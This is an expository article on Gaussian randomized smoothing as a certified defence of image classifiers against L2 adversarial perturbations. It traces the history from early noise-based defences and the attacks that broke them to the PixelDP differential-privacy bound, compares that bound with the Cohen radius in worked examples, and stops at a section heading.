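# The Gaussian smoothing certificate for L2 robustness and its tightness

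## Smoothed classifiers and certified radii

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier, such as a neural network that categorizes photographs, into a second classifier whose output comes with a proof of stability. The second classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the first classifier on every copy and returns the most common class. If that class wins by a wide margin, a short formula converts the margin into a distance, and no change to the input smaller than that distance can alter the result. The formula dates from 2019 and remains the standard one. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) start from this formula and look only for a way to evaluate it with less computation.

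### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Smoothing certificates address the problem of adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* after finding that they could make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly by changing the image so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. They used an optimization procedure to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong class of their choosing, and got AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

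In one of their comparisons, on handwritten digits, they added Gaussian noise so heavy that a person could barely read the digits, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. The changes they found by optimization were about sixteen times smaller but reduced accuracy to 0%. So a classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail on a tiny change chosen to fool it. Smoothing uses this tolerance of random noise to compensate for the weakness to chosen changes.

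An image x is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An adversary changes the image by adding a perturbation δ, whose size is measured by its L2 norm ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale of this norm. On the 0 to 255 brightness scale, a perturbation of norm 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80 levels each, a hundred by about 25, or a thousand by 8. A typical input from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, has 150,528 numbers, so a perturbation of norm 1.0 spread evenly over all of them changes each by less than one level.

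The L2 norm suits faint changes across the whole picture but is poorly suited to large changes in a few pixels. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) mentions one such change, a sticker on a road sign. A sticker that flips just 100 values from black to white has an L2 norm of 10, while the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues concern radii from 0.5 to 3.0.

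### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

Most defences against adversarial examples are empirical. The defender trains the network in a special way, attacks it with the best known methods, and reports how often it holds up. Stronger attacks developed later can overturn these results. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine such defences from a single conference and defeated six completely and a seventh in part. They point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does.

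A certificate is a proof, for a single input, that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the output, however the perturbation was chosen. That size is the certified radius R. It is a lower bound, so the output may also stay the same well beyond R. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A heavily trained network may be very hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, since the distance to its boundary has a simple formula, but that distance may be tiny.

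The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier confidently labels a dog "cat", the certificate guarantees the label "cat" for every nearby image.

### The two classifiers

The original classifier is called the base classifier, f. It is usually a neural network, but the theorem below holds for any function that assigns a class to each input. The function need not be smooth, and it can be random, returning different classes for the same input.

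The noise z follows N(0, σ²I), so each coordinate of the image receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier g returns the class c for which the probability that f(x + z) = c is highest. Geometrically, the base classifier f divides the space of images into regions, one per class, and g returns the class whose region holds the largest share of a Gaussian cloud centred on x. The top class's share is p_A, and the runner-up's share is p_B.

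The running example uses noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, under which the base classifier returns the top class with probability p_A = 0.9 and the runner-up with probability p_B = 0.1.

That standard deviation is half the range from black to white on each value. On an ImageNet-sized input, the noise has a norm of about 194, compared with radii of 0.5 to 3.0 in the ImageNet results mentioned above. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial one. The base classifier f has to recognise images this noisy, and a network trained only on clean photographs may well fail to. Cohen and colleagues therefore follow Lecuyer and colleagues and train f on noisy images.

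### The radius

The formula uses Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the function Φ. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below t, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the threshold t for which that probability is p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.2816, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.2816.

Cohen and colleagues proved the following. Suppose that under the noise f returns the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then g(x + δ) is that same top class for every δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

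R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Their proof adapts the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests. They also showed that the radius is tight, meaning nobody can prove a larger one from σ, p_A and p_B alone.

For the running example, R = 0.25 × (1.2816 + 1.2816) = 0.5 × 1.2816, or about 0.641. Within that radius, an adversary could change one value by 163 brightness levels, 100 values by 16 each, or 1,000 values by 5 each, and g would still return the same class. Measuring the perturbation in units of the noise, as the scaled shift μ = ‖δ‖/σ, is often more convenient. The example's certificate then covers every shift with μ below 1.2816, and σ drops out of the calculation.

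The radius grows slowly at first and then without limit as the vote approaches unanimity. With σ = 0.5 and p_B = 1 − p_A:

| p_A | p_B | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.127 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.641 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.163 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.545 |

An infinite radius at p_A = 1 is correct. The Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so f can return one class with probability 1 only if it returns that class almost everywhere.

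Because R is proportional to σ, doubling σ in the example would double the radius to 1.28 if p_A stayed at 0.9. But p_A generally falls as σ grows, because heavier noise destroys more of the image and the base classifier makes more mistakes.

Many papers use a simpler version, R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which replaces p_B by its largest possible value, 1 − p_A. The two versions agree in the running example. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) compares them in general, and the difference can be large when there are many classes. For example, if σ is again 0.5, p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.2, with the remaining probability spread over other classes, the full formula certifies a radius of 0.147, while the simpler one certifies nothing because p_A is below one half.

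A certification program cannot compute p_A and p_B exactly when f is a large neural network, so it estimates them by running f on many noisy copies of the input, typically 100,000, and puts a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B into the formula. An unlucky draw can make those bounds wrong, so published certificates hold with high probability, at least 99.9% in most of the experiments of Cohen and colleagues. In the running example, using these bounds reduces the radius only slightly. If f assigns 90,000 of 100,000 copies to the top class, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.897 and R falls from 0.641 to 0.632. The reduction is larger when nearly all copies are assigned to the same class. Even if all 100,000 are, the certified radius cannot exceed about 1.9 at σ = 0.5. This uncertainty comes only from sampling, since the theorem always holds for the true p_A and p_B.

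### Certified accuracy

To compare whole classifiers, researchers report certified accuracy at radius r: the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Inputs with a wrong label don't count, however large their certified radius. If the label in the running example is correct, that image counts towards certified accuracy at r = 0.5 but not at r = 1.0. Certified accuracy at r is a lower bound on g's accuracy against any attack within that radius, including attacks not yet invented.

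On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0, where random guessing would score 0.1%. They used noise levels of 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 respectively, and the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 57% to 44% as the noise increased. Better training of the base classifier raises certified accuracy without changing the theorem. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) raised it from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 by training f on adversarial examples aimed at the smoothed classifier.

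### Counting votes and averaging scores

So far f has returned only a class, and g has returned the class that f returns most often under the noise. This is hard smoothing. A neural network normally produces a score between 0 and 1 for each class, with the scores adding up to 1, and picks the class with the highest score. Soft smoothing instead averages those scores over the noise and returns the class with the highest average.

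Counting votes and averaging scores can give quite different radii for the same network. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and the network's score for "cat" is 0.6 on 90% of the noisy copies and 0.1 on the rest. Counting votes gives p_A = 0.9 and, at σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.641. The average score is only 0.55, and using 0.55 and 0.45 in place of p_A and p_B in the same formula gives a radius of 0.063. If the two scores were 1.0 and 0.4 instead, the average would be 0.94 and its radius 0.777, larger than the 0.641 from counting votes. The two methods can even predict different classes. If a network scores "cat" at 0.55 on 60% of the copies and at 0.05 on the rest, the majority vote is "cat", but the average score for "cat" is 0.35, so averaging predicts "dog".

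Votes jump abruptly from one class to another, which gives an attacker's optimization procedure little information about how to change the input. Salman and colleagues therefore attacked the averaged scores and then certified the vote count.

### From PixelDP to the Lipschitz proofs

In February 2018 Lecuyer and colleagues published PixelDP, the first defence to derive a certificate from added noise. It averages scores, and its proof uses differential privacy, a theory of how to hide single records in a database. In September 2018 Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, counted votes instead and proved a larger radius using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In February 2019 Cohen and colleagues published the radius given above, which is larger still.

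Two groups then showed that the same bound holds for averaged scores. Levine, Singla and Feizi showed this in May 2019 in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*. They wanted to certify saliency maps, which show which pixels mattered most to a network's output and consist of scores, with no votes to count. In June, Salman and colleagues gave a shorter proof of the Cohen radius by computing a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change, for a transformed version of the smoothed scores.

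## Random noise as a defence before there were proofs

Researchers were defending networks with random noise before anyone could prove that it helped. Between July 2017 and March 2018, five groups published defences that used noise or some other random change. Two of these defences classified an image by a vote or an average over many noisy copies, much as a smoothed classifier does. None of the five had a certificate, and other researchers later broke three of them with attacks.

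### What the defender deploys

The defences differ in when and how often they add noise, and this determines which function an attacker has to fool. A defender who adds noise only to the training images deploys the base classifier f, which always gives the same answer for the same image. A defender who adds noise once to each image at prediction time deploys f(x + z), whose answer can change from one run to the next. A defender who draws the noise many times at prediction time and takes the majority or the average deploys the smoothed classifier g or something close to it. Apart from sampling error, the answer is then also fixed for a given image.

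In the running example (σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1), a single draw on an unaltered image returns the runner-up class one time in ten. An attacker who can keep resubmitting that image therefore needs ten tries on average to get the wrong class. A majority vote over 100 draws would almost never return the wrong class. The answer without noise, f(x), cannot be inferred from p_A, because x is a single point in the noise cloud and f could return any class there.

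### Noise in training only

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on images with fresh Gaussian noise added, a technique called Gaussian data augmentation. They compared this with adversarial training, which usually adds one adversarial example per training image and so strengthens the network in only one direction around that image. Gaussian noise covers many directions, and they expected it to make the network's confidence fall gradually with distance from each training image. They also capped the network's activations, the values each layer passes to the next, to limit how much a small disturbance could grow on its way through the layers.

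Four months later Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, re-implemented this defence and ran their existing attack on it unchanged. The attack uses gradient descent to search for the smallest L2 perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class, and it succeeded every time. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average perturbation it needed rose from 2.04 for an ordinary network to 2.58 for the defended one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it rose from 0.56 to 0.67. Noise without the cap gave 2.66 and 0.66, so nearly all of this gain came from the noise.

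Noise augmentation moves the nearest errors somewhat further away, which can look like a solution if the test allows only small enough perturbations. In *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), training with noise of standard deviation 0.08 raised accuracy against perturbations of norm 0.15 from 12.86% to 92.84%, but the optimized attack remained much more effective than Gaussian noise of the same size.

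### One random draw: resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, randomized the input image without changing the network. They resized each 299 × 299 ImageNet picture to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then placed it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. The defence picks one of 12,528 possible patterns for each prediction. They reasoned that a perturbation found by many small optimization steps is closely fitted to one arrangement of pixels and may stop working when the arrangement shifts.

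Xie and colleagues tested the defence on 5,000 images that all of their networks classified correctly. With the random layers, one network, Inception-v3, still got 97.3% right. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%, but when the same adversarial images were passed through the random layers, accuracy was 96.9%. They then let the attacker optimize against 21 fixed patterns at once. Accuracy fell to 62.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and to 32.8% under a one-step attack that could change each value by 10 brightness levels. They did not try an attack on all 12,528 patterns, which they called "computationally impossible".

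One version of the defence averaged an adversarially trained network's predictions over 30 patterns. It came second among 107 entries in a 2017 defence competition, scoring 0.924, against 0.773 for that network alone.

### Averages over many draws

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, put the randomness inside the network. At each layer, their method draws activations at random, with replacement and with probability proportional to their size. It sets the rest to zero and scales up the ones it drew, so that each activation keeps its original value on average. The final output is an average over several passes. On CIFAR-10, against an iterative attack that could change each value by up to 4 of 255 levels, accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 31.0% for the plain network. On unaltered images, accuracy fell from 89.8%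 to 83.3%.

One result should have warned Dhillon and colleagues that their attack on the pruned network was weak. Adversarial images computed on the plain network, ignoring the defence, reduced the pruned network's accuracy to 50.8%, while images computed on the pruned network itself left it at 76.7%. An attacker who knows the defence can always ignore it, so knowing it should never make an attack weaker. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the difference to how much computation iterative attacks need on a random network and how noisy they are. They also tried adding Gaussian noise to the weights or the activations of the trained network, but neither gave any robustness. They wrote that it was an open question why pruning worked when these did not.

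Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, came closest to the vote that Cohen and colleagues later certified. They took an image of a handwritten 0, used three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack to turn it into each of the other nine digits, and sampled 10,000 random points from a small cube around each adversarial image. For most of these images, the network correctly labelled the majority of the surrounding points 0, because the attacks had pushed the image only just across the decision boundary.

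Region-based classification samples 1,000 points uniformly from a cube centred on the input, runs the network on each and returns the majority class. Cao and Gong used the largest cube that didn't reduce accuracy on a validation set. It extended 0.3 either side of the input in each coordinate for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. The success rate of the targeted L2 attack fell from 100% to 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

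Because a vote count has no useful gradient, Cao and Gong computed every attack on the underlying network and then tested the resulting image against the vote. Their strongest attacks pushed the image deeper into the wrong region, until most of the surrounding cube lay there too. These attacks reached 100% success with 70% more noise on MNIST and 100% more on CIFAR-10. When Cao and Gong kept only the smallest successful perturbation for each image, the average size rose by less, from 2.01 to 2.65 on MNIST and from 0.18 to 0.26 on CIFAR-10. They aimed to make attacks harder and did not expect to eliminate adversarial examples.

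Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, used Gaussian noise in both training and prediction. They placed a noise layer before every convolution layer, with standard deviation 0.2 at the input and 0.1 at later layers, and averaged the class scores over 50 passes, although about ten were enough for accuracy. The noise was needed in training as well as prediction, because adding it to an ordinary network only at prediction time cut accuracy to about 20% even without an attack.

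On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues ran a Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to the randomness, at several settings that gave increasing weight to fooling the network over keeping the perturbation small. At one setting, Random Self-Ensemble kept 86.06% accuracy, compared with 47.93% for the defence of Zantedeschi and colleagues and 8.93% for the undefended network. At a stronger setting, Random Self-Ensemble fell to 34.75%. Averaging over 50 passes helped until the average perturbation exceeded about 0.93, after which it did worse than a single pass. Liu and colleagues suspected that this was because most of the individual passes were wrong.

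They also offered a theoretical reason for the gain. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion shows that training with it is roughly the same as training without it and adding a penalty on the curvature of the loss. This penalty favours a function that changes slowly. The argument is approximate and describes the training objective, so it doesn't limit how far the output can move for any particular image.

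Their defence can now be given the certificate it lacked. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies because the noise at the input is Gaussian and it allows the rest of the network to be random. With the later extension to averaged scores, an image whose true average score for the top class is 0.9 has a certified radius of 0.2 × 1.2816, or about 0.256.

### The 2018 evaluation

To attack a network, an optimizer follows the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes with each pixel value. When the network is random, the gradient differs on every run. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws at every step, a method called Expectation over Transformation. It works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. The attacker needs to know the distribution of the randomness but not the particular draw the defender will use.

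Against random resizing and padding, this attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% while changing no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. An attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in ten runs out of ten. An earlier defence by Guo and colleagues (2018) used random cropping, randomly dropped pixels and patches taken from other images, and its designers had called the attacker's ignorance of the random choices "particularly crucial". Averaging gradients and approximating the steps that have no gradient reduced accuracy to 0% there too.

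Athalye and colleagues also reported 0% for activation pruning, but Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the re-implementation mistakenly left out the averaging over passes. Athalye and colleagues then doubled the number of activations drawn to recover the published accuracy of about 83% on unaltered images, which weakened the defence. Their attack mostly failed against the correct version, producing the intended wrong class less than half the time even with 10,000 steps.

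Dhillon and Carlini then tried a simpler attack. They ran the image forward through the pruned network but took the gradient from the unpruned one. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so the original conclusion about pruning was right even though the original experiment was flawed.

The evaluation covered defences from one conference and did not include region-based classification or Random Self-Ensemble. It also did not show that random networks can never be robust. In *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) trained networks with internal noise, attacked them with averaged gradients, and still found them competitive with the best defences of the time.

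Later work has mostly kept to the 2018 view or made narrower claims. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still lists randomized defences among the methods that obscure the gradient. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) studies a defence that adds fresh noise to every query, but only against attackers who cannot see inside the network and must work from its outputs. One of its two measures of success is the number of queries the attacker needs, which measures the effort an attack takes.

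### Why noisy gradients do not protect

For each image, a random classifier has a fixed probability of returning the right class and a fixed average error. An attacker wants to find nearby images where the average error is high. The randomness makes each measurement of that error's slope less precise, but it does not change where those images are.

An attacker can restore the precision by averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise. If the random part of a single gradient is ten times as large as the true gradient, averaging 100 draws reduces it to about the size of the true gradient, and averaging 10,000 draws reduces it to about a tenth of that size. The attacker often needs far fewer draws, because errors also partly cancel over successive steps. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step were enough in their attack on pruning. The noise does slow the attack, but they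 argue that taking ten seconds to break instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust.

Randomness can give lasting protection only if it changes the average function so that nearby images where the defence fails become rarer or disappear. Moving an image by a few pixels does little to change it. A network that recognises a shifted dog much as it recognises the original has much the same weaknesses in both positions, so one perturbation can work for nearly all the shifts. Large Gaussian noise on every pixel value does much more, because the vote then depends on a wide cloud of points around the image. The tests of 2017 and 2018 could not distinguish defences that flattened the average from those that only slowed the attacker's optimizer, because both kinds had high accuracy against the attacks of the day.

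### Errors under noise and adversarial errors

Another line of research asked whether a network that makes few mistakes on noisy images also resists adversarial ones. According to Li and colleagues, Fawzi and colleagues analysed this relationship in 2016 through the curvature of the decision boundary. If the boundary is a flat surface at distance D from the image, Gaussian noise crosses it with probability Φ(−D/σ), so an error rate of 10% at σ = 0.5 means that D = 0.641. A step of just over 0.641 straight towards the boundary always fools such a classifier. On an ImageNet-sized input, the noise is about 300 times longer than that step but fools the classifier only one time in ten, because hardly any of it points towards the boundary.

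The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality proves part of the link for curved boundaries. Suppose that 10% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.5 fall in the region the network misclassifies. Then at least half of all noisy copies lie within L2 distance 0.641 of that region, whatever its shape. A network with noticeable error under noise therefore has adversarial examples very close to typical noisy images.

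Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the link to check several defences whose apparent robustness Athalye and colleagues had already traced to useless gradients. They measured accuracy under plain Gaussian noise, which requires no gradient or optimizer. None of the defences did better than an undefended network, so this simple test would have exposed them before publication. They also showed that low error under noise is hard to achieve. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of standard deviation 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images, whereas an ordinarily trained network reached 95% on clean test images.

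A high error rate under noise proves that errors are near the image, but a low one does not prove that they are far away, because a region of errors can be next to the image and still be one that noise almost never hits. Suppose a network is right everywhere except inside a ball of radius 0.001 centred 0.01 from the image. On an ImageNet-sized input, noise at σ = 0.5 would practically never land in that ball, so the measured error under noise would be zero, yet a perturbation of norm 0.01 changes the answer. Error under noise and adversarial error may well be correlated across ordinary networks, but that correlation cannot certify any one image.

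If the defender deploys g, however, an attacker gains nothing by moving the image to the centre of the tiny ball, because the noise scatters the copies far from it and they are classified as before, so the vote does not change. Cohen and colleagues make this distinction when they compare their method with the earlier studies, which used a network's accuracy under noise to predict the robustness of the same network. Smoothing instead uses that accuracy to build a different classifier.

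### The missing bound

By the end of 2017 Cao and Gong had used voting, and Liu and colleagues had used Gaussian noise, training on noisy images and averaging. Neither had a limit on how far a vote share can move when the input moves. In the running example the top class has 90% of the vote at x. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share should fall only a little. To turn this into a guarantee, a defender needs the lowest share that any base classifier with 90% at x could have at x + δ. As long as that share stays above one half, the predicted class cannot change. PixelDP supplied the first bound of this kind.

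## Differential privacy as a robustness guarantee

Lecuyer and colleagues took their bound from differential privacy, which limits how much the distribution of a random output can change when a small part of the input changes.

### Hiding one record

A hospital that releases only totals from its patient database can still reveal information about a single patient. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of an attacker who asks how many patients have the sickle cell trait, and then how many patients not named X have it. The difference between the two answers shows whether X has the trait. Adding random noise to each answer hides that difference if the noise is large compared with what one patient can contribute.

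In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues worked out how much noise is enough. They defined the sensitivity of a question as the most its true answer can change when one row of the database changes. They required that, for any two databases that differ in one row, the probabilities of any given answer be within a factor e^ε of each other. A smaller ε makes the requirement stricter. At ε = 0.1, an answer with probability 0.50 for one database must have a probability between about 0.45 and 0.55 for the other.

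Gaussian noise cannot meet this requirement exactly. Far out in the tail, the ratio between the densities of two shifted Gaussians grows without limit, so some very rare answers are much more likely for one database than for the other. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*, added a small allowance for such events. With that allowance, a random procedure A is (ε, γ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

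P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(A(x′) ∈ S) + γ.

Privacy papers usually write δ for the second parameter, but here it is γ because δ stands for the perturbation. The inequality also holds with x and x′ exchanged, since each is a neighbour of the other.

Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy, according to NIST, the US standards agency. One reason it is practical is a property called post-processing, which *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists among the definition's inherent properties. Any computation on a private output is just as private as the output itself, provided that it does not use the original data again. This is because, if A is the private algorithm and h is the later computation, "h(A(x)) lands in T" is the same event as "A(x) lands in the set of outputs that h sends to T", and the definition covers every set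 of outputs.

### From records to pixels

Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database, each pixel as a record, and the class scores from a network with internal noise as the published answer. If that network is differentially private, changing a few pixels can shift the distribution of its scores only slightly.

If neighbours differ in one record, the guarantee covers an attacker who changes a single pixel by any amount, but an L2 attacker changes every pixel a little. The definition of differential privacy also works with L2 distance because it doesn't depend on counting rows. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) treats two inputs as neighbours when the distance between them is below some limit. The database version is the special case that measures distance by the number of differing rows. In PixelDP,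 a neighbouring input is any image within an L2 distance of one, and rescaling the noise gives the same guarantee for any other distance.

PixelDP does not protect privacy. Its training procedure is not private, so the trained network could still reveal its training images. Its predictions are not private either. A private database would release only one noisy answer, since averaging many would cancel the noise, but PixelDP averages many noisy runs on purpose. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that this does not weaken the robustness guarantee, because robustness requires only that the average be stable, and the privacy of a single run is enough to prove that.

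### The stability of an average

The proof starts from a lemma about averages. Let A(x) be the random score that the noisy network gives to one class, a number between 0 and 1, and let E[A(x)] be its average over the noise. If A is (ε, γ)-differentially private, then for all neighbouring x and x′

E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε E[A(x′)] + γ.

1. The average of a random number between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve of P(A(x) > t) as t runs from 0 to 1. Take the earlier cat score, 0.6 on 90% of the noisy copies and 0.1 on the rest. The probability of exceeding t is 1 up to t = 0.1, then 0.9 up to t = 0.6, then 0. The area is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, which is the average.
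2. For each fixed t, "the score exceeds t" is a set of outputs, so the privacy definition gives P(A(x) > t) ≤ e^ε P(A(x′) > t) + γ.
3. Taking the area under both sides from 0 to 1 turns the first two probabilities into E[A(x)] and E[A(x′)]. The constant γ, over an interval of length one, contributes exactly γ.

The third step depends on the range of the scores. For scores between 0 and b, the last term would be bγ, and for unbounded scores a positive γ would give no bound. The lemma also applies to votes, which are scores that are always 0 or 1.

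The robustness guarantee does not fail with probability γ, although privacy researchers often describe γ as the probability that the privacy guarantee fails. Rare outputs can shift the average of a score between 0 and 1 by at most γ, and the lemma already subtracts that worst case. As with the later certificate, error can come only from sampling.

### The robustness condition

Let p_A be the average score of the top class at x and p_B that of the runner-up. The lemma gives one bound for each at any neighbouring input x′. From x to x′, the top class satisfies p_A ≤ e^ε p_A′ + γ, where p_A′ is its average at x′. Rearranged, this becomes a floor:

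p_A′ ≥ (p_A − γ) / e^ε.

From x′ to x, the runner-up has a ceiling:

p_B′ ≤ e^ε p_B + γ.

The prediction cannot change while the floor is above the ceiling. Multiplying through by e^ε and collecting terms gives the condition that Lecuyer and colleagues proved:

p_A > e^(2ε) p_B + (1 + e^ε) γ.

The factor e^(2ε) appears because the top class's average may shrink by a factor of e^ε while the runner-up's grows by the same factor. Every other class has a lower average than the runner-up at x, so the same upper bound applies to all of them.

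### How much noise the guarantee requires

The condition needs values of ε and γ, and those depend on the noise. The standard result, known as the Gaussian mechanism, states that adding noise of standard deviation

σ = ‖δ‖ √(2 ln(1.25/γ)) / ε

makes two inputs at distance ‖δ‖ indistinguishable in the (ε, γ) sense, for ε up to 1. At ε = 1 and γ = 0.05, the square root is about 2.54, so the noise on each coordinate must be about two and a half times as large as the whole perturbation.

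The formula comes from comparing two noise distributions, one centred on x and the other on x + δ. The logarithm of the ratio of the first density to the second is called the privacy loss. Wherever the loss is at most ε, the first density is at most e^ε times the second, as the definition requires. The additive term covers the remaining points if their total probability under the first distribution is at most γ. Under that distribution, the loss is itself Gaussian, with mean μ²/2 and variance μ², where μ = ‖δ‖/σ is the scaled shift. A standard bound on Gaussian tails then leads to a formula of this type. *Our Data, Ourselves* already gave one in 2006, with 2 in place of 1.25 and the same limit of ε ≤ 1.

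For a fixed σ, the guarantee weakens gradually as the perturbation grows. If γ also stays fixed, doubling ‖δ‖ doubles ε, until ε reaches 1 and the formula no longer applies.

### Where the noise can go

The simplest choice is to add the noise to the image, as in the smoothed classifier g. The privacy guarantee then extends to the whole network by post-processing, however large the network is, because its only input is the noisy image. Lecuyer and colleagues could therefore certify architectures that earlier methods could not, because those methods have to track a perturbation through every layer.

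Post-processing also allows the noise to go in later. Suppose the network first computes g₁(x), then adds noise, then does everything else. The part after the noise is again post-processing, provided that no connection skips around the noise layer. The part before the noise needs its own analysis, because it may enlarge the perturbation. Its sensitivity Δ is the largest factor by which g₁ can stretch the distance between two inputs:

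Δ = max ‖g₁(x) − g₁(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

A perturbation δ can move the output of g₁ by at most Δ‖δ‖, so the noise has to be Δ times as large for the same guarantee. When the noise is added to the image itself, Δ = 1. For a linear layer, including a convolution, Δ is the largest singular value of the layer's matrix, which can be computed numerically.

Unless the weights before the noise layer are constrained, training increases them until the noise is small by comparison and the guarantee disappears. Lecuyer and colleagues prevented this by adjusting the weights after every training step to keep the sensitivity at or below 1. They recommend putting the noise early in the network. Multiplying the sensitivities of successive layers gives a valid bound for a deeper position, but the bound gets looser with every layer, and some common layers, such as batch normalization, do not seem to allow such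 a bound.

To avoid retraining a large ImageNet classifier from scratch, they trained an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input, and added the noise after its first convolution. They then placed it in front of Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, and trained the classifier for another 20,000 steps with the autoencoder's weights fixed. Inception-v3 needed no structural change because everything after the noise counts as post-processing.

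### The certified radius

In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues turned these pieces into a single formula for noise on the image. Solving the Gaussian mechanism for γ gives

γ = 1.25 exp(−ε²/(2μ²)).

Putting this into the robustness condition and solving for ‖δ‖ = σμ gives a radius for each ε:

R = σε / √(2 ln(1.25(1 + e^ε) / (p_A − e^(2ε) p_B))).

Because ε appears only in the proof and has no effect on the classifier, the certifier can try every allowed value and keep the largest radius. The Gaussian mechanism requires ε to be at most 1, and ε must be less than ½ ln(p_A/p_B) so that p_A − e^(2ε) p_B stays positive.

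In the running example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, ε = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.137 and ε = 1 gives 0.193. The radius is largest near ε = 0.94, where e^ε is 2.56 and e^(2ε) is 6.55, so p_A − e^(2ε) p_B is about 0.245. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 4.45/0.245, or about 18.2, and the square root of twice its logarithm is 2.41. The radius is therefore (0.94/2.41)σ, or 0.195. The formula of Cohen and colleagues gives 0.641 for the same classifier and probabilities, more than three times as much.

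The gap widens as the vote becomes more decisive. With σ = 0.5 and p_B = 1 − p_A:

| p_A | PixelDP radius | Radius of Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.127 |
| 0.9 | 0.195 | 0.641 |
| 0.99 | 0.277 | 1.163 |
| 0.999 | 0.284 | 1.545 |
| 1 | 0.285 | unlimited |

The last row gives the largest radius the PixelDP formula can certify at this noise level. With p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1.25(1 + e^ε), and the radius increases with ε up to the limit at ε = 1, where it equals σ/√(2 ln 4.648), or 0.57σ. The correct radius at p_A = 1 is infinite.

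### Where the radius is lost

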